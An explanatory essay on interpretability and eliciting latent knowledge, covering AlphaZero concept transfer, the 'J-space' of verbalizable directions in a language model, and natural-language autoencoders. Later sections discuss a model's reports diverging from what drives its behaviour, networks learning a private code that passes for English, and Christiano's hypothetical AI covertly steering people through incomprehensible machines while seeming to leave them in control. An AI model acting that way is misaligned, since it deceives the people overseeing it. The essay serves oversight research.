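AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, offers a test of both views because it learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games or being rewarded for playing like a person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could still accurately recover many human chess concepts from its network. Many of these concepts became recoverable during the period of training when the network's knowledge of openings developed fastest.

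This is good evidence that different learners can arrive at the same concepts, but it is an easy case. AlphaZero and human players start with the same board, pieces and rules, so they have far more in common than a person and a model that predicts raw video. A probe can also recover information that a network contains but doesn't use.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They compared the network's activations along lines of play that it preferred, z⁺, with those along lines it rejected, z⁻, and searched for a direction v that satisfies

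v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

while using as few of the activations as possible. Nobody had to say in advance what the concept was.

In the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues then put each candidate concept through two filters. To test whether the concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether this version chose better moves in other positions involving the same concept. To test whether it was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than patterns from human games did.

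Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, without anyone stating the concept in words. So people can acquire some of a model's knowledge even if nobody can yet write it down. But four people are too few for a reliable estimate of the gain, and they may have learned to expect AlphaZero's style in general rather than each concept. The teachability filter also removed concepts that another network couldn't learn from examples. The study therefore shows that people could learn some of what remained after filtering, but not how much of AlphaZero's knowledge they could learn overall.

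In chess, people can also check the lesson. A grandmaster who misunderstands the concept will choose worse moves, which people can use a strong program to identify. If a model taught people a new concept for judging business plans, they might have to trust the model for both the lesson and the test.

### Directions that a model can put into words

Language models make it possible to ask how much of what a network represents is ready to be stated. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a small change to an activation in one layer affects the final layer, from which the model reads off its next word. If h(ℓ, t) is the activation in layer ℓ at position t in the text, they computed

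J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over a thousand prompts and over all positions t′ from t onwards. Combined with the model's own rule for turning final activations into words, this gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation that points along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, across many contexts, to say "spider" at some point. The averaging is there to find what the model could say if the occasion arose, as opposed to what it is about to say in one particular text.

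When the model was given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the "spider" direction was among its strongest in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the text nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time.

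Typically, only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations that so few directions can form the J-space, and found that it never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. But it largely controls what the model reports. The researchers told the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split its representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside. Swapping in another concept's inside part put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping in the outside part did so in 5%, even though the researchers scaled both changes to the same size.

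### What the remainder contains

Variance measures how strong a signal is, not how much knowledge it carries, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that models can't state 90% of what they know. When Gurnee and colleagues broke the activations into separate features, most of those outside the J-space dealt with syntax and other low-level processing, which few people would want a model to report.

Some of the remainder can also enter the J-space when a question requires it. In one experiment, the model continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it was using the line length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties in the J-space, the line breaks didn't move. When they asked the model how long the lines were, numbers did appear and it answered "46".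 The same swap then changed the answer to "65". The results were similar across eleven passages.

Another of their experiments is more worrying for labels. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so its answers about the language no longer matched the information it was using to write.

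The experiment shows that a model's report and its behaviour can separate, but the researchers caused that split themselves, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would. A labeller who rewards the answer "Spanish" trains the route that leads to the report, while the writing may depend on a different route. If the two routes agree on everything she can check, her labels give no direct evidence about whether they agree elsewhere. A developer could look for disagreements by testing whether a change that alters the model's report also alters what it does.

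The method has a more basic limit as a test for mismatch, because it looks for human words. It gives one direction per token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. At some positions, the strongest words made no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these readings are noise, concepts with no one-word name, or real content they failed to recognise. If a model had a concept with no human counterpart, it might well show up there and look just like noise. The method also produces few readable results in the first third of the network, for reasons that are still unclear.

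### Describing an activation in sentences

Other methods describe an activation in whole sentences, and Gurnee and colleagues mention three. Researchers can insert the activation into a prompt and have the model itself explain it. They can train a second model to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers. Or they can train a natural-language autoencoder, in which one network learns to describe an activation in text and another learns to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Sentences can express relations and longer concepts that a list of words can't. But these methods take much more compute to run, and the descriptions may be confabulated, meaning they sound reasonable but have no basis in the activation.

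A model trained on questions with known answers is still limited by human labels, because its training examples come from cases where somebody knew what the activation meant. The autoencoder's training target is the activation itself, so nobody has to judge whether the description is right. A description that leaves out something important should make the activation harder to reconstruct.

But training on reconstruction error may reward the wrong details. A hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 1,660 bits, while an activation of 5,000 numbers recorded at four bits each takes 20,000 bits. The description has to omit most of the activation, and the training favours keeping whatever contributes most to the variance. If the J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance, a description could in principle recover 90% of the variance and omit every concept that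 controls what the model reports. The two networks could also learn a private code that reads like ordinary English but means something else, much as a reporter could in the ELK contest.

Researchers could also check a description of an activation by exchanging concepts inside the activation. If they replace "spider" with "ant" and the description still mentions a spider, the description probably came from the surrounding text. This check works only for concepts they already know how to exchange.

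### What labels could still reach

Knowledge can be difficult to state for different reasons, and labels are more useful against some than others.

The line lengths were hard to state only in that the model didn't hold them in a reportable form until someone asked. People know what a line's length is and can count characters, so they can label as many examples as they like. If training on labels can bring out any of a model's unstated knowledge, it should work here. The remaining risk is that the model learns to report lengths that, on passages nobody counts, differ from the ones it uses.

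AlphaZero's concepts were slow to teach. Even some of the best players in the world, with an easy way to check every move, had to study many positions individually. A labeller who lacks such a concept will mark good moves as mistakes, and collecting more of her labels won't correct this. She has to learn the concept before she can label new positions correctly. A developer who needed thousands of concepts would have to choose which to teach. "Qapla" may be a similar case, since people can learn languages without a dictionary, but a contractor would need far longer to learn one than to compare two translations.

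When a model's knowledge has no human counterpart, c has nothing to map it to. Christiano's example is an AI whose plan involves tiny machines that people have no concept of. The translation into human terms leaves out the machines and treats their effects as random noise, so people may appear to remain in control.

Christiano first expected this to be a severe problem but came to think it was probably manageable. He reasoned that events we can't understand are harmful only if they have consequences we can understand. Suppose the machines slightly bias events in people's brains so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. Nobody can label a description of the machines, but people can understand the question "Will people end up making more paperclips because of this plan?" An AI that designed the machines for that purpose must have represented the answer, and an honest reporter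 could give it without explaining how the machines work. Christiano held this view tentatively, and it assumes that training has already produced an honest reporter.

People therefore still have to judge a plan by its consequences, and labels can help with that to a limited extent. People can label consequences that have already happened, but waiting for them isn't safe when a bad outcome would be irreversible. They also have to think of asking about a consequence before they can label it. An AI could help by reporting that a plan relies on something it can't explain. A developer could train it to do this using concepts that other people understand but the labellers don't.

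When people fail to learn a concept from a model, a developer may find it hard to tell whether they needed more time or better examples, or whether nothing in human thought corresponds to the concept. The teachability filter used for AlphaZero can't distinguish these cases, because the student was another version of the same network. A concept could be easy for that version to learn and still mean nothing to a person.
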